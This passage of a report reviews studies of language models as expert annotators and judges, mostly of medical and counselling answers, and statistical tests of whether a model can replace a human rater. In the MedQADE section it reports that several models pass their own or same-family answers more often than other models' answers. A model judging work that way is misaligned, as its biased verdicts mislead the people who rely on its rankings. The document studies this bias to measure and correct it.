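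In the *DOCKET* check, a researcher upheld 97 of 102 labels after seeing them, and the five disagreements were borderline. This suggests only that few of the sampled labels were clearly wrong. The 95% agreement isn't an estimate for the whole dataset, because the researcher took about ten items from each of eleven labelling steps and spread them across the different labels, regardless of how common each label was. With ten items, even a perfect score for one step is compatible with a true error rate of about 30%.

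The project also ran two checks with the model's labels hidden. In one, a person and the model agreed on 87% of 52 pairs of claims from public comments. In the other, a reviewer confirmed 80% of 51 cases in which the model had labeled a final rule as borrowing wording from a comment. Because the tasks were different, the gap between these figures and 95% doesn't measure anchoring. The reviewer also examined 19 cases that the model had put in other categories and found borrowed wording in most of them, which a check of only the positive labels would have missed.

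The company could hide the model's labels on a random tenth of the items and show the rest. If the items without labels take 50% longer, as in the Polish study, the doctors would spend only 5% more time in total than if it showed every label. The company could then estimate how much visible labels influence the doctors by comparing how often they agree with the model on the two sets of items. It could also put a few deliberately wrong labels among the visible ones and count how many the doctors accept, as long as it removes them afterwards.

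### Models that screen annotators

A model can also check the annotators. Ventirozos and colleagues had Gemini redo all 5,440 linking tasks that people had completed, and compared its answers with those from each of 44 annotator accounts. They had decided in advance to question an account only if it agreed poorly with both the model and other annotators. Few tasks had answers from two people, and no account met both conditions. The researchers then removed two accounts based only on their poor agreement with the model, with kappas of 0.03 and 0.23.

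The researchers reviewed every affected record by hand and found that both accounts had misunderstood the task. In one case, the word "Alarm" was linked to a power socket and a leather steering wheel. The researchers replaced the 30 records with Gemini's answers. Agreement between people and the model then rose from 0.687 to 0.693, while agreement between people stayed the same.

Removing the people who agree least with a model raises average agreement with that model, whether or not they were wrong. Replacing their labels with the model's raises it further if the new labels count in the comparison, because the model's labels are then compared with themselves. In *Auto-Features* the change was tiny because it affected only 30 records, but stricter screening could change a panel a great deal.

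Suppose the company's model agrees with its 16 hospital doctors on 90% of answers and with its 4 community doctors on 80%, for an average of 88%. If the company removes the community doctors as unreliable, agreement rises to 90% and the model appears more accurate. But the panel now represents the profession less well, because the average share of answers its doctors label unsafe falls from 12% to 10%, further from the profession's 15%.

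For prescriptive labels, disagreement with a model is a sensible reason to review an annotator's work, provided that a person then checks the disputed labels against the guidelines. For descriptive labels, a doctor who often disagrees with the model may hold a view that is already underrepresented on the panel.

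## Comparing models with trained reviewers, field by field

Before the company relies on a model as a verifier or a judge, it needs to know whether the model judges answers about as well as another doctor would. The fairest test is to score both the model and a doctor against the same reference labels, which that doctor didn't help set. Few studies do this. Most compare the model with a majority vote or an average of several experts, but compare the experts with one another in pairs. This gives the model an easier test, because a vote or an average is steadier than one person's labels and so easier to match.

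### Dietitians and psychologists in 2024

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two chatbot answers to each of 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 did the same task. It agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, when guessing would give about 50%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. GPT-4 agreed more often with members of the public who did the task than with the experts, at 80% in both fields.

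The reasons people and GPT-4 gave for their choices help explain the gap. GPT-4 tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the experts often preferred short answers that a patient could follow. GPT-4 also overlooked some advice that the experts considered harmful. One psychologist, for example, objected strongly to an answer that suggested a likely diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms.

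The study was too small to measure the gap precisely. GPT-4's overall scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each is a count out of 25 questions. The standard error would then be about 10 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4 and the experts. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with each profession by 4 points, or one question.

### Marking short medical answers

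More recent models have come much closer to physicians on a narrower task. For *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) built the MedQADE dataset from fill-in-the-gap flashcards that German medical students use to revise. Five models filled the gap on 3,800 cards, and ten physicians marked the resulting 19,000 answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. All ten marked the answers to 200 of the questions. For the rest, two physicians marked each answer, and the tenth also marked it if there was no majority. Nine models then marked the same answers. Both the physicians and these models could see the flashcard's own answer as a guide.

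On the 200 shared questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.69 with the majority of ten physicians. This is just below the average of 0.71 that Philipp and colleagues found when they compared each physician with the majority of the other nine. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.61, but this is a less fair benchmark because the model was compared with a majority, not with individual physicians.

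Even the fairer comparison slightly favours the model because of how ties are handled. When the physicians split evenly, there is no majority, so the answer is left out of the model's score. But removing one physician from an even split leaves a majority for the opposite label, so the answer counts against every physician who marked it. The panel had no majority on 21 of the 1,000 shared answers. Without those answers, the physicians would have matched the majority about 90% of the time instead of 88.3%, compared with 87.8% for the model. The gap is still small, but the model's kappa could plausibly be between 0.62 and 0.75, and showing that the model could take a physician's place would require a replacement test.

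The result also depends on who the physicians were. All ten co-wrote the paper, and eight worked in neurology departments, although the flashcards prepare students for a general medical examination. A panel with more specialties might have agreed more on questions outside neurology, which would have raised the standard for the model.

Physicians and models differed most in how often they abstained. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two models closest to the physicians, never abstained in 19,000 answers. The instructions allowed abstaining only for lack of expertise, and the models' prompt described them as medically knowledgeable, so they had little reason to abstain. Still, a company using these instructions could not count on the model to flag answers that a doctor should check.

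Philipp and colleagues also tested whether models favour their own answers or those of models in the same family. Four of the five models that marked their own answers passed them more often than models from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, the small model Qwen3-4B, passed its own answers 4 points less often. In five of six comparisons, models also passed answers from another model in their family more often, by 4 to 12 points.

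Some of this 8-point bias may be general leniency, because a model that passes everyone's answers too readily would show the same pattern. Checking whether the model is more lenient towards its own answers than towards other models' answers would separate general leniency from self-preference. In either case, a company comparing its chatbot with rivals should choose a judge from a different model family, since a bias of this size could easily reverse a close ranking.

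### Judging answers against written criteria

Many medical tests now give the judge a list of criteria and ask whether an answer meets each one. HealthBench, the OpenAI test from which Borgohain and Mariathas took their cases, works this way. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapts 79 of its conversations with patients to Japanese healthcare, with 1,022 criteria. One criterion rewards telling a person with chest pain to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. To test possible graders, two physicians per case judged whether an answer met each criterion, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements.

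The researchers tested five models in nine configurations. The models' kappas against the final labels ranged from 0.59 to 0.70, while the physicians' kappa with each other was 0.51. The models had the advantage of being compared with settled labels rather than with another rater, so their higher kappas don't show that they were better than the physicians.

Hisada and colleagues also report how closely the physicians matched the final labels, using a balanced F1 score. This score gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, and here it is close to the share of labels that match. The first and second physicians scored 0.86 and 0.90, while the models scored 0.80 to 0.85. But this comparison favours the physicians, because they helped produce the final labels. They agreed on 75.6% of criteria, and on the other 24.4% the final label had to match one of them, so each physician matched half of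 those on average. If the final labels kept everything they agreed on, the physicians would match an average of 75.6% + 12.2% = 87.8% however good or bad their judgement was, which is almost exactly the average of their two scores, 0.88.

A physician who had no part in the final labels would be a fairer standard, and we can roughly estimate how well one would do. If physicians make mistakes independently and equally often, two who agree on 75.6% of criteria are each right about 86% of the time, since 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76. A third such physician would match the final labels slightly less often, about 85% of the time, because the first two would occasionally both be wrong. The best graders therefore seem about as good as another physician, and the weakest, GPT-6.1 Sol, seems somewhat worse.

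Models compare less favourably with physicians on some of the original English cases. On 52 cases from HealthBench's own test of graders, models scored about 0.67 against individual physicians' labels, while the physicians scored 0.73 against one another. Both scores use individual physicians' labels as the reference, so neither group benefits from being scored against a settled label.

Agreement also doesn't show how strict a grader is. All nine configurations gave lower scores than the physicians' final labels. On a scale where a perfect answer scores 1, GPT-6.1 Sol's scores were 0.22 too low on average, and those of Qwen3.8-27B, the grader that Hisada and colleagues chose, were 0.05 too low. This error matters at least as much as kappa to a company that wants to know how good its chatbot is, and not just which version is better. Letting Qwen3.8-27B reason before answering lowered its kappa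 from 0.70 to about 0.65.

A grader can also correctly apply a criterion that is wrong for the patients. In one case about chest pain, a direct translation of the original criteria required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 chatbot answers met it. After the researchers changed the number to Japan's, 48 of the 54 did. A company in Japan using a grader that perfectly matched the translated criteria would have been relying on the judgement of doctors from the wrong country.

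*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made one of the fairest comparisons. Three senior physicians, who had not written the criteria, made 1,296 judgements about a model's interpretations of 159 Chinese laboratory reports. The grader was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and its kappa against the physicians' majority was 0.86. Each physician was compared with the other two, with a fourth deciding when those two disagreed, so nobody was scored against a standard that included their own labels. The physicians' kappa averaged 0.81.

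The model's small lead was not the same for every kind of criterion. These are F1 scores, averaged over met and unmet criteria:

| What the criterion covers | Model | Physicians' average |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating clinical scores | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Identifying relevant findings | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Naming the evidence that applies | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recommending next steps | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 0.85 | 0.80 |
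| Avoiding critical errors | 0.91 | 0.93 |

The physicians did better only on the criteria for critical errors, such as misusing an important threshold, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. But these criteria are the closest to the company's "unsafe" label, so the overall figure may overstate how well the model would serve the company's purpose. Zhao and colleagues had also used the same model to help check the criteria against medical guidelines, so the resulting criteria may have given it an advantage.

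### Counselling and emotional support

Deciding whether a reply is empathic takes more interpretation than checking a laboratory value. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, all co-authors of the paper, rated the conversations using 21 questions from four published or new rating schemes. Crowd workers and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same questions.

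The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large differences between ratings more heavily than small ones. Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between the model and the middle of the three experts' ratings, and 0.33 between crowd workers and the same middle rating.

The model again had the easier test. A standard formula gives a rough idea of how well another expert would have done against an average of k experts, when two experts typically agree at level r:

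expected agreement = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

With three experts and r = 0.58, the result is about 0.68, so the model was probably somewhat less reliable than a fourth expert. It had also seen three examples with experts' scores for each set of conversations. Even so, it was much closer to the experts than the crowd workers were.

Its performance varied widely between questions, as these examples show:

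| Question about the reply | Between two experts (median) | Model and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Does it encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Does it explore the person's experiences and feelings? | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Does it offer practical support? | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Does it communicate an understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Does it show an understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.53 | 0.35 |
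| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The fourth and fifth questions are almost the same, but they come from rating schemes that use different conversations and scales. The model did better than a typical pair of experts on one and worse on the other, so a result for "empathy" in one dataset may not hold in another.

For some labels, experts may also be the wrong people to ask. In one of the datasets, the people who had shared their problems rated how supported they felt by the reply. On six questions, crowd workers agreed with them more (median kappa 0.33) than experts did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers and the people seeking support may both have rated too generously. But if the label is meant to record how supported people feel, the people seeking support are the target population.

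Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested newer judges on replies that GPT-5.6 had written to distressed Reddit users. They grouped the behaviours in the replies into soothing the person, offering another way to see the situation (reframing), and endorsing the person's own view of events or of other people. Two annotators from a university counselling programme rated 60 replies, and the researchers compared the average of their ratings with those of two models. The third column below applies the same formula to estimate how well another expert would have matched that average:

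| Behaviour | Between the two experts | Expected for another expert | Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The models seem worse than another expert at recognising soothing and better at recognising endorsement. The evidence for the lead on endorsement is weak, because with so few replies, the experts' 0.40 is compatible with anything from 0.04 to 0.64. Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the models outperformed the experts. They also used Qwen's scores to choose some replies with high endorsement and some with low, which makes agreement easier to measure but probably higher than it would be on ordinary replies.

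By majority vote, members of the public spotted only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had found. They considered replies written in the style of a friend about as helpful as those in the style of a therapist, although the models' ratings showed clearly more endorsement in the friend-style replies.

### The results together

Values in the table are kappas unless shown as percentages. "Pairs" means the study compared experts with one another, and "held out" means it compared each expert with a standard that others set.

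| Task | Reviewers | Human agreement | Model agreement | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better nutrition answer (Szymanski and colleagues) | 10 dietitians | 75% (pairs) | 64% | GPT-4, 2024 |
| Choosing the better mental health answer (Szymanski and colleagues) | 10 psychologists | 72% (pairs) | 60% | GPT-4, 2024 |
| Rating empathy (Kumar and colleagues) | 3 communication experts | 0.58 (pairs) | 0.60 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 |
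| Marking short medical answers (Philipp and colleagues) | 10 physicians | 0.71 (held out) | 0.69 | Gemini 3 Flash, 2026 |
| Rating emotional support (Chi and colleagues) | 2 counselling-trained annotators | 0.40–0.80 (pairs) | 0.63–0.72 | Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, 2026 |
| Checking criteria for health advice (Hisada and colleagues) | 2 physicians per case | 0.51 (pairs) | 0.59–0.70 | Five models, 2026 |
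| Checking criteria for laboratory reports (Zhao and colleagues) | 3 senior physicians | 0.81 (held out) | 0.86 | gpt-oss-120b, 2026 |

In the two rows with held-out reviewers, the model is close to a single physician, slightly below in one and slightly above in the other. Every row concerns health or emotional support, so the table is weak evidence about fields such as law or teaching.

The table can't show how much models have improved since 2024, because the tasks changed too. MedQADE allows a better comparison because all its models marked the same answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a kappa of 0.60, and its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, 0.69. But newer or larger models aren't always better judges. On the Japanese criteria, Qwen3.8-27B, small enough to run on a single graphics processor, did as well as Claude Opus 5.5 and better than GPT-6.1 Sol.

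Models also no longer seem to agree more with the public than with experts. GPT-4 did in 2024, but the newer model judges tested by Kumar and colleagues and by Chi and colleagues mostly agreed more with experts than with lay raters. Better models may be part of the reason. The newer judges also received definitions of what to look for, whereas GPT-4 had to rate which answer was better overall without them.

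### Which labels are easier for a model

Explicit criteria seem to improve agreement. The highest agreement in the table comes from narrow criteria about laboratory reports, and the weakest results come from an open question about which answer is better. Physicians also agreed with each other more when they had criteria. The ten MedQADE physicians had an alpha of 0.60 when marking answers correct, for which they had written rules, and 0.21 when rating how difficult the question was, for which they had none. But criteria don't guarantee high agreement. Hisada and colleagues' physicians had detailed criteria and reached only 0.51, and even on the laboratory reports, both the model and the physicians did worse when judging whether a response had applied the evidence correctly to the patient.

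It is less clear how much reference answers help. Physicians and models both had a reference answer in MedQADE, which plausibly made marking simpler, but none of these studies compared results with and without one. A company whose patients ask open questions will often have no single reference answer to provide.

Labels are easier to apply when they depend on visible cues, at least in conversations. For example, experts and the model were both fairly consistent about whether a reply asks a question or gives advice. Kumar and colleagues found that the model tended to do well on the same labeling questions as the experts (a correlation of 0.67). A company could therefore make a first guess at where a model will struggle by checking how well its doctors agree on each type of label.

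The evidence that models are worse than people at inferring unstated meaning is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly at recognising when emotions were dismissed, which can be done in friendly words. For example, the experts considered it dismissive to remark that everyone wishes things were different. But the newer models did fairly well on endorsement, which can also be subtle and which the experts disagreed about most. Unstated meaning seems to make labelling harder for both models and experts, and it doesn't reliably widen the gap between them.

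Only MedQADE tested abstention, and it didn't test whether a model can recognise its own likely mistakes. The company could tell the model to refer an answer to a doctor whenever its label might well be wrong. Gemini 3 Flash differed from the physicians' majority on about 12% of answers. If a similar model referred answers at random, about 12% of them would be mistakes, so referral is useful only if the actual share is clearly higher. As with a verifier's flags, the company can only find out by having doctors check a sample of the referred answers and a sample of the rest.

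## Testing whether a model can take an annotator's place

In the MedQADE study, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' majority almost as well as a typical physician did (a kappa of 0.69 against 0.71). A company that wants to use such a model in a doctor's place has to decide how large a gap it can accept, then show that the true gap is probably no larger. A replacement test does this by checking whether the model's labels fit the panel about as well as a panel member's do. The test requires the model's own label for every item, so a verifier that only accepts or rejects existing labels would first have to label the items itself.

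### Why a fixed threshold doesn't work

Whether a model's score is good depends on how often people agree on the task, so a fixed cutoff, such as 80% accuracy or a kappa of 0.6, isn't enough to judge it. Calderon and colleagues compared six models from 2024 with human annotators on ten datasets. In one, crowd workers chose which of 16 relationships linked a pair of words. GPT-4o matched the majority on only 38% of the items, yet it passed their replacement test because any two workers agreed only 33% of the time. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68% of the items but failed the test. The failure may partly reflect a lack of data, since each expert had judged only about 82 items.

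An ordinary significance test doesn't solve the problem either, because it assumes that the model and the doctor are equally good, and a small study rarely provides enough evidence to reject that assumption.

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the model is worse than the doctor by more than some margin. The company has to produce enough evidence to reject that assumption, so the model usually fails if the study is small. Medical researchers use the same method to show that a cheaper or more convenient drug is not much worse than the standard one.

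### The Alternative Annotator Test, step by step

Calderon and colleagues' Alternative Annotator Test applies this idea to each annotator in turn. Suppose three of the company's doctors and a model have each labelled the same 100 answers. The company sets one doctor aside, then scores that doctor and the model on each answer by the share of the other two doctors who chose the same label. The one with the higher score is the better match for the other two doctors on that answer. With only two labels to choose from, the model and the doctor tie on most answers.

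The company then calculates two advantage probabilities:

model's advantage = share of answers on which the model's score is at least as high as the doctor's

doctor's advantage = share of answers on which the doctor's score is at least as high as the model's

In a made-up example with 100 answers, the doctor fits better on 12, the model fits better on 10, and 78 are ties. Ties count for both, so the model's advantage is 0.88 and the doctor's is 0.90. Because a model is much cheaper than a doctor, the test allows it to be slightly worse. With a margin of 0.1, the company has to show that the model's advantage is less than 0.1 below the doctor's.

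To do so, it gives each answer a 1 if the doctor fitted better, a −1 if the model did, and a 0 for a tie. These values have an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.471, which gives:

t = (average − margin) / (standard deviation / √number of answers) = (0.02 − 0.10) / (0.471 / √100) ≈ −1.70

The one-sided p-value is about 0.046. If the model were worse by the full margin, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 4.6% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so the model would win if this were the only doctor.

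The company repeats the calculation for the other two doctors, which gives the model three chances of a lucky win. Calderon and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5% at most. It works even when the tests depend on one another, as they do here, because each doctor helps to set the standard for the other two. The company sorts the three p-values and compares the smallest (k = 1), the middle one (k = 2) and the largest (k = 3) with these limits:

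limit = k × 0.05 / (3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)) ≈ k × 0.009

The limits are about 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The largest p-value that meets its limit counts as a win, and so do all smaller ones. If the p-values for all three doctors are 0.046, none meets even the most lenient limit.

A model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. This one has no wins, so it fails, although it was only 2 points behind each doctor. The failure means that the company hasn't collected enough evidence, not that the model is worse. With the same proportions on about 130 answers, it would have won against all three doctors. To choose between several models, Calderon and colleagues suggest comparing each model's average advantage over the annotators, which doesn't depend on the margin.

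*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) used the test to justify an automated judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash and three graduate students decided whether a chatbot's answers to 120 questions matched the correct ones. With a margin of 0.1, the model won against two of the three students. The procedure produces a p-value for each student, but the paper gives only one, 0.027, so readers can't check the correction.

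### How the margin and rare labels affect the result

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.1 when the annotators are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are trained workers or students, and 0.2 when they are experts, whose time costs the most. The company's annotators are doctors, so it would use 0.2, which gives the invented result above a t of about −3.8. The model would pass easily. It would pass even if each doctor fitted better on 19 of the 100 answers and the model on only 10.

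The choice of margin matters just as much with real data. On the ten datasets, almost no model passed with a margin below 0.05, and almost every model passed with a margin above 0.3. A company that picks its margin after seeing the results can therefore get nearly any answer it wants. A wide margin for experts is also questionable when the labels concern safety, because the harm from a missed overdose may outweigh the savings on a doctor's time. Calderon and colleagues mention the consequences of mistakes as a reason to choose a different margin.

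The test has a more serious problem when one label is rare. Suppose all three doctors agree on every answer and call 10 of the 100 unsafe, while the model calls every answer safe. Each doctor fits better than the model on 10 answers and ties with it on 90, so the model's advantage is 0.90 and the doctor's is 1. With a margin of 0.2, t is about −3.3, so the model passes against all three doctors even though it misses every unsafe answer.

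Something similar happened in Calderon and colleagues' own data. Experts rated summaries from 1 to 5 for consistency with the original text, and gave a 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral 7B, a small model, was the only model tested that also gave mostly 5s, and it passed the test for consistency. But its scores correlated at only 0.12 with the experts' scores across all the qualities they rated. For data dominated by one label, Calderon and colleagues propose a version of the test that gives more weight to rare labels. The company should use this version, or include many more unsafe answers in the test than its chatbot normally produces.

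On eight of the ten datasets, at least one model passed without seeing any examples, and on a ninth, at least one passed when the researchers added four labelled examples to the instructions. But a single verdict for a dataset can hide large differences within it. When the models rated images of skin lesions, they all passed on questions about colour but had trouble with shape, such as whether a border was irregular. In a dataset about emotional support for queer teenagers, all six models passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine qualities. The company would learn more by testing each main type of advice separately, although each test needs its own sample of answers.

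### Mixed panels without fixed annotators

The Alternative Annotator Test requires knowing who assigned each label and having about 30 or more labels from each annotator. Many datasets don't meet these conditions, either because many people each labeled a few items or because the researchers didn't publish annotators' identities. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) introduced a test that works on any dataset with at least three human labels per item. Three members of this team had also developed the earlier test.

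The AltRA-Test measures how much a panel's agreement changes when a model replaces one person. Suppose the company has 100 answers, each labeled by several doctors. A computer draws 100 answers at random, so some appear more than once and others not at all. For each one, it picks three of the doctors' labels, then swaps one for the model's label to make a mixed panel. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the doctors' panel and for the mixed panel. It repeats this for several hundred rounds, and the model passes if, in at least 95% of them, the mixed panel's alpha is no further below the doctors' alpha than the permitted drop.

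The permitted drop depends on how much people disagree. For panels of three it is:

permitted drop in alpha = 0.1 × (1 − alpha among people)

The ten MedQADE physicians had an alpha of 0.60. At that level, the mixed panel's alpha may be 0.04 lower. For larger panels, this drop is multiplied by 3/n, where n is the number of labels per item, because replacing one label then has less effect.

A drop of 0.04 sounds stricter than it is, because a third of the pairs in a mixed panel still consist of two doctors. If the model uses each label about as often as the doctors do, the panel's alpha falls by only two thirds of the gap between the doctors' alpha with one another and the model's alpha with a doctor. We can use this to work out how far a model may fall short:

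| Alpha between people | Permitted drop in the panel's alpha | Lowest permitted alpha between the model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.885 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.13 | 0.087 | 0 |

In practice the model has to do somewhat better than the values in the last column, since it must stay within the limit in 95% of the rounds. Alpha's correction for chance also helps with rare labels. In the example where three doctors agreed perfectly and the model called every answer safe, the mixed panel's alpha would be about 0.46 instead of 1, and the model would clearly fail.

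The new test suits the company well, which could send each of 100 answers to any three of its 20 doctors and need only 15 labels per doctor. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, 88% of the models that made fewer errors than the human annotators passed with 100 items, and 98% passed with 200. Fewer than 5% of the models that made more errors passed. The simulated models were all clearly better than, clearly worse than or exactly as good as the annotators, so we can infer little from these rates about a model that is slightly worse.

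### Results on twenty datasets

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can process every kind of data, which left 201 pairs of a model and a dataset. When the models reasoned before answering, which was the default, they passed in 71 pairs, or 35.3%. When the researchers counted each model's best result from up to five prompting methods, it rose to 95 pairs, or 47.3%. This figure is probably too high, because extra attempts give a model more chances to pass by luck. A company that picks the best of several prompts should confirm the result on new items.

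The dataset mattered more than the model. These four results are for the default prompt:

| Task | Alpha between people | Alpha with one label from a model (range across models) | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.77–0.79 | All |
| Quality of image captions | 0.87 | 0.64–0.85 | None |
| Intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 0.18–0.61 | None |
| Persuasiveness of arguments | 0.31 | 0.01–0.18 | None |

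The best model narrowly failed on the image captions. It lowered alpha by only about 0.02, but the permitted drop was 0.013 because people agreed so closely. The failures on loneliness and persuasiveness were much larger. A model can therefore do poorly on a task with high human alpha and well on one with a fairly low alpha. None of the 20 tasks involved doctors judging medical answers, so the company can't tell from these results what to expect.

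Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, the same number as Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. In 49 of the 71 default passes, the mixed panel agreed more than the people had among themselves. In four other cases, alpha stayed the same or rose but the model still failed because the estimate was too uncertain.

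One dataset had known correct answers, which made it possible to check the test itself. The dataset contains small photographs of things such as aeroplanes and cats, and people identified them correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when items have clear answers and people rarely make mistakes, but the company's borderline medical answers are a harder case.

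### Two tests of whether a model looks human

Another approach is to test whether anyone could tell the model from a human annotator. In their Statistical Turing Test, He, Leng and colleagues (2025, *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*) replaced all of one person's labels with a model's, measured the group's alpha, and repeated this for each person. The model passes only if the average alpha stays within a set margin of the original, whether above or below it. The margin is a fraction, chosen by the researchers, of the difference in alpha between two groups of people who labelled the same items.

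GPT-4o mini passed on film ratings and failed on judging whether political statements about Covid were true. He and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fact-checking, but their figures don't support such a clear contrast:

| | Film ratings | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha with GPT-4o mini in one person's place | 0.199 | 0.100 |
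| Alpha with random labels in one person's place | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |

On the political statements, the model left alpha almost unchanged and failed only because the results varied too much. Even random labels lowered alpha by just 0.008, well within the average margin, though they failed too. The test could hardly distinguish a good annotator from a useless one, because people agreed so little and one person out of 43 makes such a small difference.

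The calculation also treats each random resample of the items as a new observation, so researchers can make the result look more certain by running more resamples, without collecting more labels. The AltRA-Test avoids this by using the spread of the resampled results directly.

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, tested 54 models on a narrower task. The models and three human annotators scored 1,994 chatbot answers as wrong, partly right or right by comparing them with a reference answer. The researchers first kept the 36 models whose scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the people's average. They then compared each model's average kappa with the three people to the people's kappas with one another:

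z = (model's average kappa − average kappa between people) / standard deviation of the kappas between people

Han and colleagues called 23 models "human-like" because their z was between −1 and 1. Another four had a z above 1, meaning they agreed with the people more than the people agreed among themselves. Han and colleagues called these four "super-consistent" and put all 27 models in the top tier. They leave open whether the super-consistent models are more reliable than people or overlook details that people reasonably disagree about.

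Three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation comes from three numbers. If one annotator is careless, the three kappas will probably differ more, and a weaker model can count as human-like. The z-scores also don't match the human average of 0.801 that the paper reports. Llama 3.1 70B had a kappa of 0.798, which is below that average, but a z of +0.61. The z-scores seem to be based on an average of about 0.78. With 0.801, roughly half of the 27 models would drop out of the top tier.

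The four methods differ most in how they treat a model that agrees with people unusually well:

| Method | What researchers compare | A model that agrees more than people do | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Annotator Test | The model and each held-out person, against the rest | Passes | At least 3 known annotators, 50–100 items |
| AltRA-Test | Panels with and without one label from the model | Passes | At least 3 labels per item from anyone, about 100 items |
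| Statistical Turing Test | Groups with and without the model in one person's place | Fails if the rise exceeds the margin | Two groups labelling the same items, at least 80 items |
| Judge's Verdict | The model's kappas with people and people's kappas with one another | Enters the top tier as "super-consistent" | 3 annotators (1,994 items in the study) |

It makes little sense to reject a model for agreeing too well on prescriptive labels, since everyone is supposed to apply the same rule, but on descriptive labels such a model may hide real differences of opinion. Omar and colleagues offer a two-sided version of their test to reject models that agree too well. With the usual margin, it passed 3% of the simulated models that were better than people, while the standard version passed 98%.

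### What a pass means

A model that passes the Alternative Annotator Test or the AltRA-Test fits this panel about as well as one of its members does, within the chosen margin. Neither test shows that the panel is right, and a model can pass because it makes the same mistakes. Calderon and colleagues warn that researchers could make a model look good by comparing it with weak annotators, and they ask researchers to always report how well the annotators agreed.

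Passing the test also doesn't show that the panel represents anyone else. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model for their test always gives the panel's majority label, so reflecting a minority's view doesn't improve a model's result. If all 20 of the company's doctors took part, a model could pass by winning against ten hospital doctors, even if it lost to all four community doctors.

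The AltRA-Test has the same tendency. A random draw of three of the 20 doctors will include at least two who work in hospitals 91% of the time. In simulations with two groups of annotators who held different views, a model whose labels reflected the view of a small minority rarely passed, even when it made fewer errors than the annotators did. Researchers can run the test separately within each group if every item has at least three labels from that group.

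Both tests also calculate their uncertainty from the sample of items, not the sample of people. If three doctors label 1,000 answers, the result will be very precise for those three doctors, but another three could lead to a different result.

When people agree very little, even a clear pass is almost no evidence that a model can replace an annotator. The earlier table of permitted drops shows that a model that agrees with people no more than chance would predict can be within the AltRA-Test's margin once human alpha falls to about 0.13. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that assigned labels at random began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Alpha is below that level in five of their own 20 datasets, which account for 39 of the 201 pairs, and in both of He and colleagues' datasets.

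Agreement can be low on expert panels too. The three psychiatrists who rated chatbots' replies to distressed people reached an alpha of 0.2 on only one of eight factors, active listening. A model that passed the test on the other seven might understand the replies as well as a psychiatrist does, or it might be guessing.

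## Checking whether agreement hides shared errors

A model can pass a replacement test by making the same mistakes as the panel. The company therefore needs to know when agreement between its doctors and a model, or among several models, is evidence that a label is right. The usual argument is that two sources are unlikely to make the same mistake, so if they agree, both are probably right. This assumes that the sources err independently, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely.

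### How overlapping errors raise agreement

Suppose two sources each label 80% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe. How often they agree depends on how many answers they both get wrong:

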